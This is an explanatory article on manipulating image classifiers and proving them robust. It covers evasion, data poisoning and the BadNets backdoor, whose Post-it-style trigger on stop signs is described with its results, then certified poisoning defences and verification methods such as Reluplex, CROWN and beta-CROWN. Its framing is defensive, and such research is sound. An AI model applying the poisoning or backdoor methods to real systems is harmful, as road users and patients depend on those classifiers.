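# Proving neural network robustness and detecting poisoned training data: which guarantees are achievable for image classifiers

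## Two ways to manipulate an image classifier, and what a guarantee says about each

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one of a fixed set of classes. Most are neural networks, which are functions with many parameters that training adjusts using labelled examples. Car makers use classifiers to recognise road signs and hospitals use them to read scans, so it matters whether somebody can make one fail on purpose. Adversarial machine learning studies such attacks and the defences against them. The field includes proofs that no manipulation of a stated kind and size can change a classifier's answer.

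*Evasion* means changing an input so that a trained classifier misclassifies it. *Poisoning* means adding, removing or altering training examples so that the classifier trained on them misbehaves. Both are older than today's image networks. Researchers evaded spam filters in 2004 and poisoned a system for recognising computer worms in 2006, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025).

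### From pixels to class scores

A standard dataset of German road signs divides them into 43 classes. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes three classifiers for this dataset, used as test problems in a yearly contest between programs that prove properties of neural networks. The largest classifier takes images of 64 by 64 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image is a list $x$ of 12,288 numbers, usually scaled from 0 to 1. The network turns that list into 43 scores, $f_1(x)$ to $f_{43}(x)$, and predicts the class with the highest score.

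Training looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the total error on the labelled images $(x_i, y_i)$ small:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_i L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The loss $L$ measures how far an image's scores are from its label. Each labelled image adds one term to the sum, and a planted image has the same weight as a legitimate one.

### What planted images can do

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) used that fact to attack a detector for US road signs. Their dataset had 8,612 images in three groups: stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They made copies of training images, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note onto the sign in each copy, labelled the altered stop signs as speed limits, and trained the network on the result. The network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed limits. On unaltered images its average accuracy was 89.3%, compared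 with 90.0% for a network trained without the altered images. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled the photograph a speed limit with 95% confidence.

This is a *backdoor*, a behaviour planted in training, and the yellow square is its *trigger*, the pattern in an input that sets it off. Other poisoning only lowers accuracy, on all kinds of input, and Vassilev and colleagues note that the owner can usually detect it by watching ordinary performance figures. A backdoored network passes that check because the owner's test images do not contain the trigger. A backdoor can still lower accuracy on clean images, though. When Gu and colleagues used a picture of a bomb as the trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which an owner who looked at each class separately might have noticed.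 In targeted poisoning, the attacker uses no trigger and aims at a few particular inputs. A backdoor attack is more demanding, since the attacker has to plant images during training and later put the trigger in front of the camera.

Gu and colleagues assumed the attacker was a hired trainer who could change the training procedure or even set the parameters by hand. The proven guarantees against poisoning assume a weaker attacker, who controls at most $k$ training examples (the *poisoning budget*), while the defender runs the training honestly. These guarantees therefore don't protect a buyer who downloads a trained network from a stranger.

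### How large a change, and in which norm

A proof against evasion needs a precise meaning for "small change". Let $\delta$ be the list of changes to the 12,288 numbers. Two measures of its size, or norms, are in common use:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number, and the L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance. The *perturbation radius*, written $\epsilon$, is the largest change, measured in the stated norm, that a claim covers. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an L-infinity radius of 8/255 (about 0.031) on a scale from 0 to 1 lets an attacker change every colour value in the image by up to 8 levels at once. The road-sign problems in the competition have radii of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15. These must be in levels, because a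 radius of 1 on the 0-to-1 scale would allow every possible image.

Guarantees in different norms are not interchangeable. If an attacker shifts all 12,288 values by the full 8 levels, the L2 distance is about 3.5. A guarantee with an L2 radius of 0.5 doesn't cover that attack, but it does cover a change of 127 levels to a single value. Neither radius covers the Post-it note, because a yellow square on a red sign changes many values by a large amount.

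With the radius fixed, the property to prove is *local robustness*: every input within $\epsilon$ of one given image $x_0$ gets the same label as $x_0$. Researchers usually write it in terms of the *margin*, the score of the correct class $y$ minus the highest other score. For a correctly classified image, local robustness holds if the margin stays positive over the whole region:

$$\min_{\|x - x_0\| \le \epsilon} \Big( f_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x) \Big) > 0$$

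Suppose a stop sign scores 5.0 for "stop" and 3.2 for its nearest rival. The margin for this image is 1.8, but the formula concerns the worst image in the region. A proof can cover that image without finding it, by showing that the "stop" score never falls below, say, 4.1 anywhere in the region and that no other score rises above 3.9. *TorchLean* (2026) states this as a theorem for computer-checked proofs. If the two ranges overlap, they don't show whether another label can win, because the lowest "stop" score and the highest rival score may belong to different images.

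A proof of local robustness for one photograph of a stop sign does not carry over to another photograph. Methods that cover all inputs cannot handle networks as large as local methods can. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) explains that designers therefore check a set of images and use the results to estimate robustness on the rest.

### Sound, complete and certified

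A *verifier* is a program that takes a network, an image and a radius and tries to determine whether local robustness holds. It can return a proof, a counterexample or "unknown". A verifier is *sound* if it never claims to have proved a false property. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Unsoundness is the worse flaw, because an unsound verifier can declare an image robust when it isn't, whereas an incomplete one only leaves some robust images without a proof. The competition's scoring reflects this, awarding 10 points for a correct answer and deducting 150 for a wrong one. A verifier that is sound in theory can still give wrong answers because of bugs. Of the thirteen tools that Ladner and colleagues ranked, eight gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample, including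 the winner, which gave one.

A *certificate* is a proof that a prediction cannot change under a stated set of manipulations. It does not show that the prediction is correct. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) emphasize in *Lipschitz Thinking*, if a network confidently labels a stop sign as a speed limit, a certificate can show that it will keep doing so under every manipulation in the set. The usual summary figure is therefore *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that also have a certificate at the stated radius.

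Certified accuracy can be well below ordinary accuracy. One network in the 2026 competition classifies small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. The organisers' report gives its accuracy on 10,000 test images as 57.19% and its certified accuracy at 8/255 as 35.49%. A complete verifier reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per image on another 1.34%. The network is therefore both right and robust on between 35.49% and 36.83% of the images. On roughly a fifth of the test images, it is right but a counterexample exists within the radius.

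### Two guarantees against poisoning

For poisoned data the literature offers guarantees about two different things, the predictions of the trained classifier and the performance of a detector.

The prediction guarantee has the same shape as local robustness, with training sets in place of images. Write $F_D(x)$ for the label that a classifier trained on the dataset $D$ gives to $x$. A certificate for $x$ with budget $k$ states that

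$$F_{D'}(x) = F_D(x) \quad \text{for every training set } D' \text{ within } k \text{ changes of } D$$

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) count each insertion or deletion as one change, so replacing an image counts as two. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) instead count altered examples, and they treat an attacker who may replace an example separately from one who may only alter it within a radius. Attack budgets from different papers therefore need converting before they are compared.

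The defender can compute such a certificate from data that are already poisoned. If the attacker made at most $k$ changes, the clean dataset is within $k$ changes of the poisoned one, so the certified prediction is the one that clean data would have produced. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) applies the same reasoning to backdoors, provided that the certified image $x$ already contains the trigger. In our example, $x$ must be the stop sign with the yellow square on it, because a certificate for the bare sign does not extend to the sign with the square. A certificate for $x$ shows that the planted examples did not affect its label, but it does not help if a cleanly trained classifier would have misread the sign with the square anyway.

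The detection guarantee concerns *dataset screening*, which means searching a training set for anomalous examples and removing them (the detection methods have their own section below). Let $P$ be the planted examples in $D$ and $S$ the examples that the detector flags. The guarantee limits both kinds of error:

$$|P \setminus S| \le \beta\,|P| \qquad \text{and} \qquad |S \setminus P| \le \gamma\,|D \setminus P|$$

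Here $\beta$ limits the share of poisons that the detector misses, and $\gamma$ limits the share of honest examples that it wrongly flags. If 100 of 10,000 road-sign images are planted, with $\beta$ = 5% and $\gamma$ = 1%, removing the flagged images leaves at most 5 planted ones and discards at most 99 honest ones. These bounds don't limit how much the remaining poisons can change the classifier's predictions. Whether five planted images are enough for a backdoor depends on the classifier and its training, and Sosnin and colleagues cite attacks that did severe damage by altering less than 1% of the training samples.

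### Three strengths of guarantee

Guarantees also differ in how certain they are. A *deterministic* guarantee holds without exception within its stated scope. Sound verifiers provide deterministic guarantees for evasion. Sosnin and colleagues provide them for poisoning, but only for small linear models trained from one fixed starting point, with the training data in one fixed order.

A *probabilistic* guarantee holds except with a small stated probability $\alpha$, which comes from the method's random sampling. The main example is *randomized smoothing*, which classifies an image by majority vote over many noisy copies of it. *SoK*, a survey of the field (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), defines the error so that it depends on the method's random draws and not on the input, so an attacker cannot raise $\alpha$ by choosing a particular image. But across 10,000 images, an $\alpha$ of 0.1% could still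 produce up to ten false certificates on average.

A *conditional* guarantee holds only if an assumption about the data or the attacker is true. Detection guarantees tend to be conditional because, according to a result reported by Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features in the data unless we make assumptions about the attack. For example, a yellow square on a sign could be sabotage or a local custom. The detection guarantee from the same work rests on the assumption that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the dataset, and does not apply if it isn't.

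Every certificate protects against an attacker only if the attacker stays within $\epsilon$ or $k$. Still, a computer can prove that no training set within $k$ changes alters a given label, because this depends only on the data and the training procedure. Whether the backdoor is the strongest feature, however, depends on what an unknown person did.

### Why surviving known attacks is weaker

Many defences have none of these guarantees and are trusted because known attacks fail against them. An attack is a search for a counterexample, so a failed attack shows only that one search found nothing. Sampling doesn't help because the space is too large. If each colour value can change by up to 8/255, a single 64-by-64 image of a road sign has roughly $10^{15{,}000}$ distinct versions. By contrast, even a conditional guarantee covers every attack that meets its assumption, including attacks that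 nobody has invented.

Vassilev and colleagues recount that Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting manipulated inputs, and that Tramèr and colleagues later circumvented thirteen published defences with attacks designed for each one. Defences against poisoning have the same weakness, and *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gives the prospect of stronger adaptive attacks as a reason to want proofs.

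An attack can also fail for reasons other than the network's robustness. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried published sticker attacks on four commercial car models. The stickers had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, though against certain functions an attack worked every time. Part of the explanation was that the cars store a sign's position once they detect it, so an attacker trying to hide a sign must keep it undetected until the car has passed. Storing the position helps the driver, but it isn't evidence that the network's margin stays positive.

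Attacks are still useful for measurement because each successful attack proves that the classifier is not robust on that image. True robust accuracy therefore lies between certified accuracy, the lower limit, and accuracy under attack, the upper limit. A large gap between the two limits means that the attack is too weak or the verifier's bounds are too loose, but the gap alone is not enough to tell which.

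## How a verifier proves that no small change alters the label

A verifier cannot try every image in the region, so it works with the formula the network computes. Verification methods differ in how closely they follow that formula and how much computation they need. Researchers developed most of them for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), a simple component.

### ReLU networks as piecewise linear functions

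A neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and applies an activation function to the total $z$. For a ReLU that function is $\max(z, 0)$, so the neuron outputs $z$ when $z$ is positive (it is "on") and 0 otherwise (it is "off"). Once we fix which neurons are on, the whole network is a linear function of the pixels, because each neuron outputs either $z$ or 0. Minimising a linear function over a box of pixel values is easy. The difficulty is that $n$ neurons can have up to $2^n$ on/off patterns.

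Many neurons never switch between on and off within a small region. If a neuron's total keeps the same sign for every image within the radius, the neuron is stable and a verifier can treat it as linear. An *unstable neuron* can be on or off within the region, and only unstable neurons make the problem hard.

The margin over one rival class is the difference between two scores, so a verifier can attach it to the network as one more linear layer and repeat the proof for each rival. The following margin has one pixel $x$, which ranges from −1 to 1, and two neurons $p$ and $q$. It is small enough to check by hand:

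$$m(x) = 0.6 - p + 2q, \qquad p = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \quad q = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$$

For negative $x$, both neurons are off and the margin is 0.6. Between 0 and 0.5, only $p$ is on, and the margin falls as $0.6 - x$. Above 0.5, both are on, and the margin rises as $x - 0.4$. The minimum is 0.1, at $x = 0.5$, so the label cannot change. Nobody can trace the graph of a real network this way, so a verifier has to prove by other means that the label cannot change.

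### Exact encodings

An exact encoding turns the network and the statement "the margin is not positive" into constraints that have a solution if and only if a counterexample exists. A solver then searches for a solution. Any solution it finds is a counterexample, and showing that none exists proves robustness.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) uses satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), a family of methods that combine logical case distinctions with arithmetic. A standard SMT solver would treat every ReLU as either on or off, which could produce $2^n$ linear problems for $n$ ReLUs. Reluplex postpones these choices. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, and gives each neuron one variable for its total input and another for its output. These two variables may temporarily violate the ReLU relation, and Reluplex repairs the violations one at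 a time.

In the paper's example, a two-neuron network always outputs its input unchanged, and Reluplex has to find an input between 0 and 1 whose output is at least 0.5. It sets the output to 0.5, which leaves one neuron with an output of 0.5 but a total of 0. It repairs this mismatch by raising the total to 0.5, then adjusts the input to match and gets a valid input of 0.5 without splitting into cases. In their experiments, Katz and colleagues let Reluplex split on a neuron only after repairing it five times. On networks for aircraft collision avoidance with 300 ReLUs each, splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle all the others.

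Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, used mixed-integer programming, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose that the total $z$ of an unstable neuron lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$. Its output $y$ and a switch $s$ then satisfy

$$y \ge 0, \quad y \ge z, \quad y \le u\,s, \quad y \le z - l\,(1 - s), \quad s \in \{0, 1\}$$

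If $s = 1$, these constraints force $y = z$. If $s = 0$, they force $y = 0$. Narrow ranges $[l, u]$ help the solver because they make more neurons stable, and stable neurons need no switch. Tjeng and colleagues measured this benefit on a classifier for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, at an L-infinity radius of 0.1. Their solver averaged 3.5 seconds per image. When they computed the ranges over all valid images instead of only those within the radius, the average rose to 58 seconds, and the mean number of search steps rose from about 2 to 650.

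Newer complete verifiers use the same encoding. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* extends it to several images at once. The verifier follows each image's region separately through the early layers and merges the regions at a later layer, where the network computes similar values for all of them. This made verification 2.3 times faster on average.

Exact solvers can still take exponential time because the general problem is NP-complete (the next section covers the consequences). But any sound lower bound on the margin is enough for a proof if it is above zero, and such bounds can take little computation.

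### Interval bounds

The cheapest method is *interval bound propagation*, which computes a range for every neuron, layer by layer. If each input $j$ of a neuron lies within $r_j$ of a central value $c_j$, the neuron's total lies in the range

$$\sum_j w_j c_j + b \;\pm\; \sum_j |w_j|\, r_j$$

where $w_j$ are the weights and $b$ is the constant. Applying the ReLU to both ends of this range gives the range of the neuron's output.

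In the example, the total of $p$ runs from −1 to 1, so $p$ lies between 0 and 1. The total of $q$ runs from −1.5 to 0.5, so $q$ lies between 0 and 0.5. The lowest margin these ranges permit is $0.6 - 1 + 2 \times 0 = -0.4$. Because this bound is negative, it does not settle whether the label can change.

The error comes from treating $p$ and $q$ as independent. $p$ equals 1 only when the pixel is 1, and then $q$ is 0.5, not 0. Tjeng and colleagues note that intervals are optimal for the totals of the first layer, because the pixels vary independently. After that, the neurons share inputs, and errors pass from each layer to the next. Interval bounds therefore quickly become too loose to be useful for ordinary networks, although developers can train a network so that the intervals stay narrow.

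### Linear relaxation

A verifier can preserve the dependence on $x$ by bounding each neuron with linear functions instead of numbers. Plotted against its total, the output of an unstable neuron is a bent line, flat up to zero and rising after it. The smallest convex region that contains this line between $l$ and $u$ is a triangle:

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le \frac{u}{u - l}\,(z - l)$$

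Ehlers used this triangle in the tool Planet, in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017). The triangle is tighter than the relaxation in Reluplex, according to *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019). Letting the switch $s$ in the mixed-integer encoding take any value between 0 and 1 gives the same triangle. For neuron $p$, the constraints $y \le s$ and $y \le z + 1 - s$ then add up to $y \le (z + 1)/2$, the triangle's upper edge.

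A linear programming solver can minimise the margin over all the triangles together, but this is slow for large networks and hard to run on graphics processors (GPUs). *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced a faster method called CROWN, which keeps only two lines per unstable neuron. For a ReLU, the upper line is the triangle's upper edge, and the lower line is $y \ge \alpha z$ with a slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. DeepPoly, which another group published soon afterwards, belongs to the same family of methods.

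CROWN works backwards from the margin to the pixels. At each ReLU layer it replaces every neuron with one of its two lines, using the lower line if the neuron's coefficient is positive and the upper line if it is negative, so that the result can only be lower than the true margin. It then substitutes the formula for the neuron's total and moves to the layer before. In the example, $p$ has a negative coefficient, so the upper line $0.5x + 0.5$ takes its place. The coefficient of $q$ is positive, and the lower line $\alpha(x - 0.5)$ takes its place:

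$$m(x) \;\ge\; 0.6 - (0.5x + 0.5) + 2\alpha(x - 0.5) \;=\; (0.1 - \alpha) + (2\alpha - 0.5)\,x$$

The result is always a linear function $a \cdot x + c$ of the pixels, and its minimum over an L-infinity region of radius $\epsilon$ around $x_0$ has a simple formula:

$$a \cdot x_0 + c - \epsilon \sum_i |a_i|$$

For an L2 region, the Euclidean length of $a$ replaces the sum. With $\alpha = 0$, the lower line in the example is $0.1 - 0.5x$, which has a minimum of −0.4 at $x = 1$. This minimum is no better than the interval bound, although the line shows that the margin is positive wherever $x$ is below 0.2.

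In a deeper network, the triangles in later layers also need ranges $[l, u]$. CROWN computes them by treating each hidden neuron as the output and running the same substitution. Zhang and colleagues used CROWN to bound a network with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. The method also works for smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, as long as one line bounds the curve from above and another from below.

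### Optimised slopes

Every slope between 0 and 1 yields a sound bound, so a verifier is free to look for the best one. In the example the bound as a function of the slope is

$$0.1 - \alpha - |2\alpha - 0.5|$$

which is −0.4 at $\alpha = 0$, −2.4 at $\alpha = 1$, and highest at $\alpha = 0.25$, where it is −0.15. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, search for good slopes with gradient ascent, the same kind of step-by-step improvement that trains networks. Their method has become known as α-CROWN. It doesn't need to find the best slopes to be sound, because the bound is valid wherever the search stops.

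Even the best slope fails in the example, and a linear programming solver would do no better, because the lowest margin over the triangles is also −0.15. It occurs at $x = 0.5$, where the triangle for $p$ allows a value of 0.75 although the true value is 0.5. Xu and colleagues explain that optimal slopes always reproduce the linear programming bound if the ranges $[l, u]$ are fixed. α-CROWN can exceed that bound in deeper networks because it also optimises the slopes used to compute the ranges, which makes the triangles smaller.

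### Zonotopes and star sets

Some tools carry a set of possible values forwards from layer to layer. A *zonotope* is a central point plus several directions, each multiplied by a coefficient between −1 and 1. The totals of $p$ and $q$ form a zonotope with centre $(0, -0.5)$ and the single direction $(1, 1)$. This is a line segment, whereas intervals would give a full rectangle. A linear layer maps one zonotope exactly to another. At an unstable ReLU, the tool encloses the bent line between two parallel lines and adds a new direction to cover the gap between them. For $q$ those lines have a slope of 0.25, which happens to be the best slope here, so a zonotope also gives −0.15.

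A *star set* also allows linear constraints on the coefficients, so it can describe exactly the part of a set where a given neuron is on. A tool can compute the exact set of outputs by splitting at every unstable neuron, though each split can double the number of sets. Among the competition entries that Ladner and colleagues describe, CORA and PyRAT use zonotopes, and nnenum and NNV use star sets. NNV starts with coarse approximations and moves to exact analysis only if they fail.

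### Branch and bound

When a bound is too loose, a verifier can use *branch and bound*, which divides the region into cases and bounds each one separately. The verifier keeps splitting the cases whose lower bound is still negative until every case has a positive lower bound or one yields a counterexample. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* shows that Reluplex and Planet are both branch-and-bound methods.

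A verifier can split the range of a pixel or the behaviour of a neuron. Splitting pixels works for networks with a handful of inputs, but in a road-sign image, halving the range of one of the 12,288 values changes very little. Verifiers for image classifiers therefore usually split on an unstable neuron, with one case where it is on and another where it is off. The neuron is linear in both cases, so it no longer needs the triangle relaxation.

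Splitting on $p$ settles the example. If $x$ is negative, $p$ and $q$ are both 0 and the margin is 0.6. If $x$ is zero or positive, $p$ equals $x$, and the lower line for $q$ gives

$$m(x) \;\ge\; 0.6 - x + 2\alpha(x - 0.5)$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ the terms in $x$ cancel and the bound is 0.1. Both cases have a positive margin, so the property holds over the whole range, and 0.1 is also the true minimum. The best slope for $q$ has moved from 0.25 to 0.5, so it is worth optimising the slopes again after a split.

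#### Split constraints

In this example, the condition "$p$ is on" is a range of pixel values. In a real network, the split neuron may be ten layers deep, and the images that switch it on form an irregular region. CROWN can make the neuron linear in each case, but it still minimises over the whole original box, including images that don't belong to that case.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solved this problem with a multiplier $\beta \ge 0$ for each split neuron. To see the effect, suppose that the verifier splits on $q$ instead of $p$ and keeps the original range for $p$. In the case where $q$ is on, backward substitution gives the lower line $1.5x - 0.9$. Its minimum over the box is −2.4, at $x = -1$, where $q$ is actually off. β-CROWN subtracts a multiple of the total of $q$:

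$$1.5x - 0.9 - \beta\,(x - 0.5)$$

Wherever $q$ is on, $x - 0.5$ is at least zero, so the subtraction never raises the line and the bound remains sound. The subtraction does raise the line where $q$ is off, which removes the false minimum. Setting $\beta = 1.5$ improves the bound from −2.4 to −0.15. As with the slopes, the verifier finds $\beta$ by gradient ascent, and any permitted value gives a sound bound.

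Multipliers also make the search complete. The on/off patterns of $p$ and $q$ include one that cannot occur, with $p$ off and $q$ on, because no number is both below 0 and above 0.5. A verifier that ignores the constraints gets the line $2x - 0.4$ for this pattern and a bound of −2.4, with no neuron left to split. It would be stuck with neither a proof nor a counterexample. Xu and colleagues pointed out this gap and called a linear programming solver to close it. With multipliers $\beta_p$ and $\beta_q$, the line becomes

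$$2x - 0.4 + \beta_p\,x - \beta_q\,(x - 0.5)$$

Setting $\beta_q = \beta_p + 2$ cancels the terms in $x$ and leaves $0.6 + 0.5\beta_p$, which grows without limit as $\beta_p$ increases. A lower bound can grow without limit only if the case contains no inputs, so the verifier can discard that case. Wang and colleagues proved that branch and bound with these multipliers is sound and complete.

#### Many cheap cases

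β-CROWN's advantage over linear programming is speed per case. Wang and colleagues compared verifiers on 100 robustness properties of a small CIFAR-10 network, with an hour allowed for each. A verifier based on linear programming examined about 1,000 cases per property in an average of 2,368 seconds and ran out of time on 36% of the properties. β-CROWN with the same splitting rule examined about 510,000 cases in 226 seconds and ran out of time on 6%. That is roughly two seconds per case against half a millisecond, because a GPU can bound many cases at once.

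The order of splitting also affects the number of cases and the running time. The rule in that comparison is to split the neuron with the highest estimated increase in the bound. With a refined rule, the verifier runs a quick bound computation on the most promising neurons before choosing one. This reduced the average to 208,000 cases and 118 seconds.

Branch and bound can certify far more images than a single bound. On 200 test images for an MNIST classifier with a radius of 0.3, CROWN alone reached a certified accuracy of 1%, while β-CROWN with branch and bound reached 70.5%. Attacks showed that no verifier could exceed 76.5%. β-CROWN averaged 21 seconds per image, compared with 0.1 seconds for CROWN.

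### Searching for a counterexample

Bounds cannot prove a false property, so most verifiers also run an attack, usually *projected gradient descent*. It starts from an image in the region, changes the pixels a little in the direction that lowers the margin, moves any pixel that has left the region back to its edge, and repeats. If the constant in the example were 0.4 instead of 0.6, the true minimum would be −0.1, and a descent from $x = 0.2$ would move right until it found a negative margin near $x = 0.5$. Running the network on that input would disprove the property without any bounds. A descent from a negative $x$ would not move, because the margin is flat there, so it helps to try several starting points.

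Verifiers schedule this search differently. Ladner and colleagues describe SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that runs the attack first and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN. Another tool, Agate, runs the attack and the proof in parallel. NNV first tests a fixed number of sample inputs.

SobolBox, another entry in the competition, estimates the range of the network's outputs by sampling and optimisation, and declares the property proved if that range contains no violation. Its developer acknowledges that such answers are unsound, because the true range may be wider than the estimate.

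### Cutting planes

Splitting removes the triangle of one neuron at a time. A *cutting plane* is an extra linear inequality that every real computation of the network satisfies but some points of the relaxation violate. It can constrain several neurons jointly, whereas each triangle constrains only one.

At $x = 0.5$ the triangles allow $p = 0.75$ together with $q = 0$. But the totals of $p$ and $q$ always differ by 0.5, and a ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers, so $p - q \le 0.5$ for every input. Adding this inequality proves the property without any splitting:

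$$m = 0.6 - (p - q) + q \;\ge\; 0.6 - 0.5 + 0 = 0.1$$

The hard part in a large network is finding inequalities that help. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, combines α-CROWN and β-CROWN with two cutting-plane methods called GCP-CROWN and BICCOS. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) compared β-CROWN with and without BICCOS. On a set of 30 properties of small image classifiers, the cutting planes raised the number proved from 20 to 25, and attacks showed that at most 29 could be proved. On a much larger network for Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, the number rose only from 135 to 138 out of 200.

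### Shrinking the cases during the search

β-CROWN could in principle recompute the range of every hidden neuron for every case, which would make the triangles smaller as the search proceeds. This is too expensive in practice, so implementations compute the ranges once at the start and keep them. Clip-and-Verify makes updates affordable by reusing linear functions that the verifier has already computed.

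Its simpler variant, *relaxed clipping*, shrinks the box of pixel values. A split constraint on a hidden neuron implies a linear constraint on the pixels, because CROWN has already bounded that neuron's total between two linear functions of the pixels. For each pixel, the verifier sets all the other pixels to the values that make the constraint easiest to satisfy and calculates how far this one can move without violating it. It cuts off the rest of the pixel's range, then evaluates the stored linear functions over the smaller box to get new ranges for the hidden neurons. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a full recomputation for a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons takes about 10 seconds per case, while re-evaluating the stored functions takes 0.3 seconds.

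Splitting on $q$ shows what this can achieve. If $q$ is on, clipping shrinks the box to between 0.5 and 1, where $p$ is stable and the margin is exactly $x - 0.4$. If $q$ is off, the box shrinks to between −1 and 0.5, which lowers the upper edge of the triangle for $p$ to $(x + 1)/3$. Both cases then have a bound of 0.1:

| Case | No split constraint | With multiplier β | With clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
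| $q$ on ($x \ge 0.5$) | −2.4 | −0.15 | 0.1 |
| $q$ off ($x < 0.5$) | −0.4 | −0.15 | 0.1 |

Clipping can also remove inputs for which the property is already proved. With a slope of 0 for $q$, CROWN's lower line was $0.1 - 0.5x$, which is positive for every $x$ below 0.2, so only the inputs from 0.2 to 1 remain to be checked. On that range $p$ is stable, and a slope of 0.5 for $q$ gives the bound 0.1, so the proof needs no split. A slope of 0.25 would not have removed any inputs, because its line is flat at −0.15. The line with the best minimum is therefore not always the best one for clipping. Zhou and colleagues clip this way when they split on inputs, and clip with the constraints from split neurons when they split on neurons.

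*Complete clipping* tightens the range of a chosen hidden neuron directly, without changing the box, by minimising the neuron's linear bound subject to the constraints. With a single constraint, the bound is a piecewise linear function of one multiplier, so the verifier can find the exact optimum by sorting the points where the slope changes. With several constraints, it improves one multiplier at a time. Complete clipping takes more computation than shrinking a box, so in large networks the verifier applies it only to the neurons that seem most likely to improve the final bound.

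Reducing the number of cases doesn't reduce the running time proportionally, and can even come with an increase. On a benchmark of control networks with few inputs, complete clipping reduced the number of cases by 96%, from 142 million to 5.3 million, but the running time fell from 115 to 84 seconds. On another benchmark, of networks for computer systems, complete clipping halved the number of cases but nearly doubled the running time, from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds. Relaxed clipping was faster than no clipping on both benchmarks.

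Clipping gives moderate gains for image classifiers. On Tiny ImageNet, it raised the number of properties that β-CROWN proved from 135 to 140, or from 138 to 144 when β-CROWN was combined with BICCOS. At most 157 of the properties could be true, because attacks disproved the rest. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers of α,β-CROWN added clipping to their tool for that competition.

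### Semidefinite relaxations

A *semidefinite relaxation* relates all the neurons to one another, so nobody has to find the right cutting planes. It first describes the ReLU exactly in terms of products. If $y$ is the output and $z$ the total, then $y \ge 0$, $y \ge z$ and $y(y - z) = 0$. The method then replaces the product of every pair of neurons with a new variable and arranges these variables in a matrix. In a real computation each entry would equal the product it replaces, but the relaxation requires only that the matrix be positive semidefinite. This means that the square of any weighted sum of neurons, computed from the matrix entries, cannot be negative. That condition is convex, so a solver can find the true minimum of the relaxed problem.

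Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)²*, study a tighter version, the *doubly non-negative* relaxation. It represents each neuron by two non-negative parts and also requires every product in the matrix to be non-negative. In the example, let $p^- = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ and $q^- = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5 - x)$. Then $x = p - p^-$ and $x - 0.5 = q - q^-$, and since a total cannot be positive and negative at once, $p\,p^- = 0$ and $q\,q^- = 0$. Subtracting the two equations and multiplying the result by $p - q$ gives

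$$(p - q)^2 = 0.5\,(p - q) - p\,q^- - q\,p^-$$

Neither $p\,q^-$ nor $q\,p^-$ can be negative, so $(p - q)^2 \le 0.5\,(p - q)$, which means $p - q$ lies between 0 and 0.5. This is the cutting plane from before, and it proves that the margin is at least 0.1. The doubly non-negative relaxation contains every fact the derivation uses, so it reaches the exact answer without a split. The standard semidefinite relaxation doesn't require those two products to be non-negative, so the last step of the derivation doesn't hold for it.

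The drawback is the size of the matrix, which grows with the square of the number of neurons. Each step of the usual solvers takes time proportional to the cube of the matrix's dimension. Zhang and colleagues tested networks with $k$ hidden layers of $k$ neurons, and the standard solver ran out of memory at $k = 11$, or 121 hidden neurons.

They therefore replaced the matrix with the product of a narrow two-column matrix and its transpose, which needs far fewer variables. The new problem is not convex, so a solver can stop at a local minimum. Its value may be above the true minimum, which would make it unsound as a lower bound. Zhang and colleagues added a check that tests whether the solver has found the true minimum of the relaxation. The check never accepted a wrong solution in their experiments, but their implementation requires solving a semidefinite problem as large as the original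 one. Until somebody finds a check that needs less computation, the method reduces the work of finding a bound but not of proving that the bound is valid.

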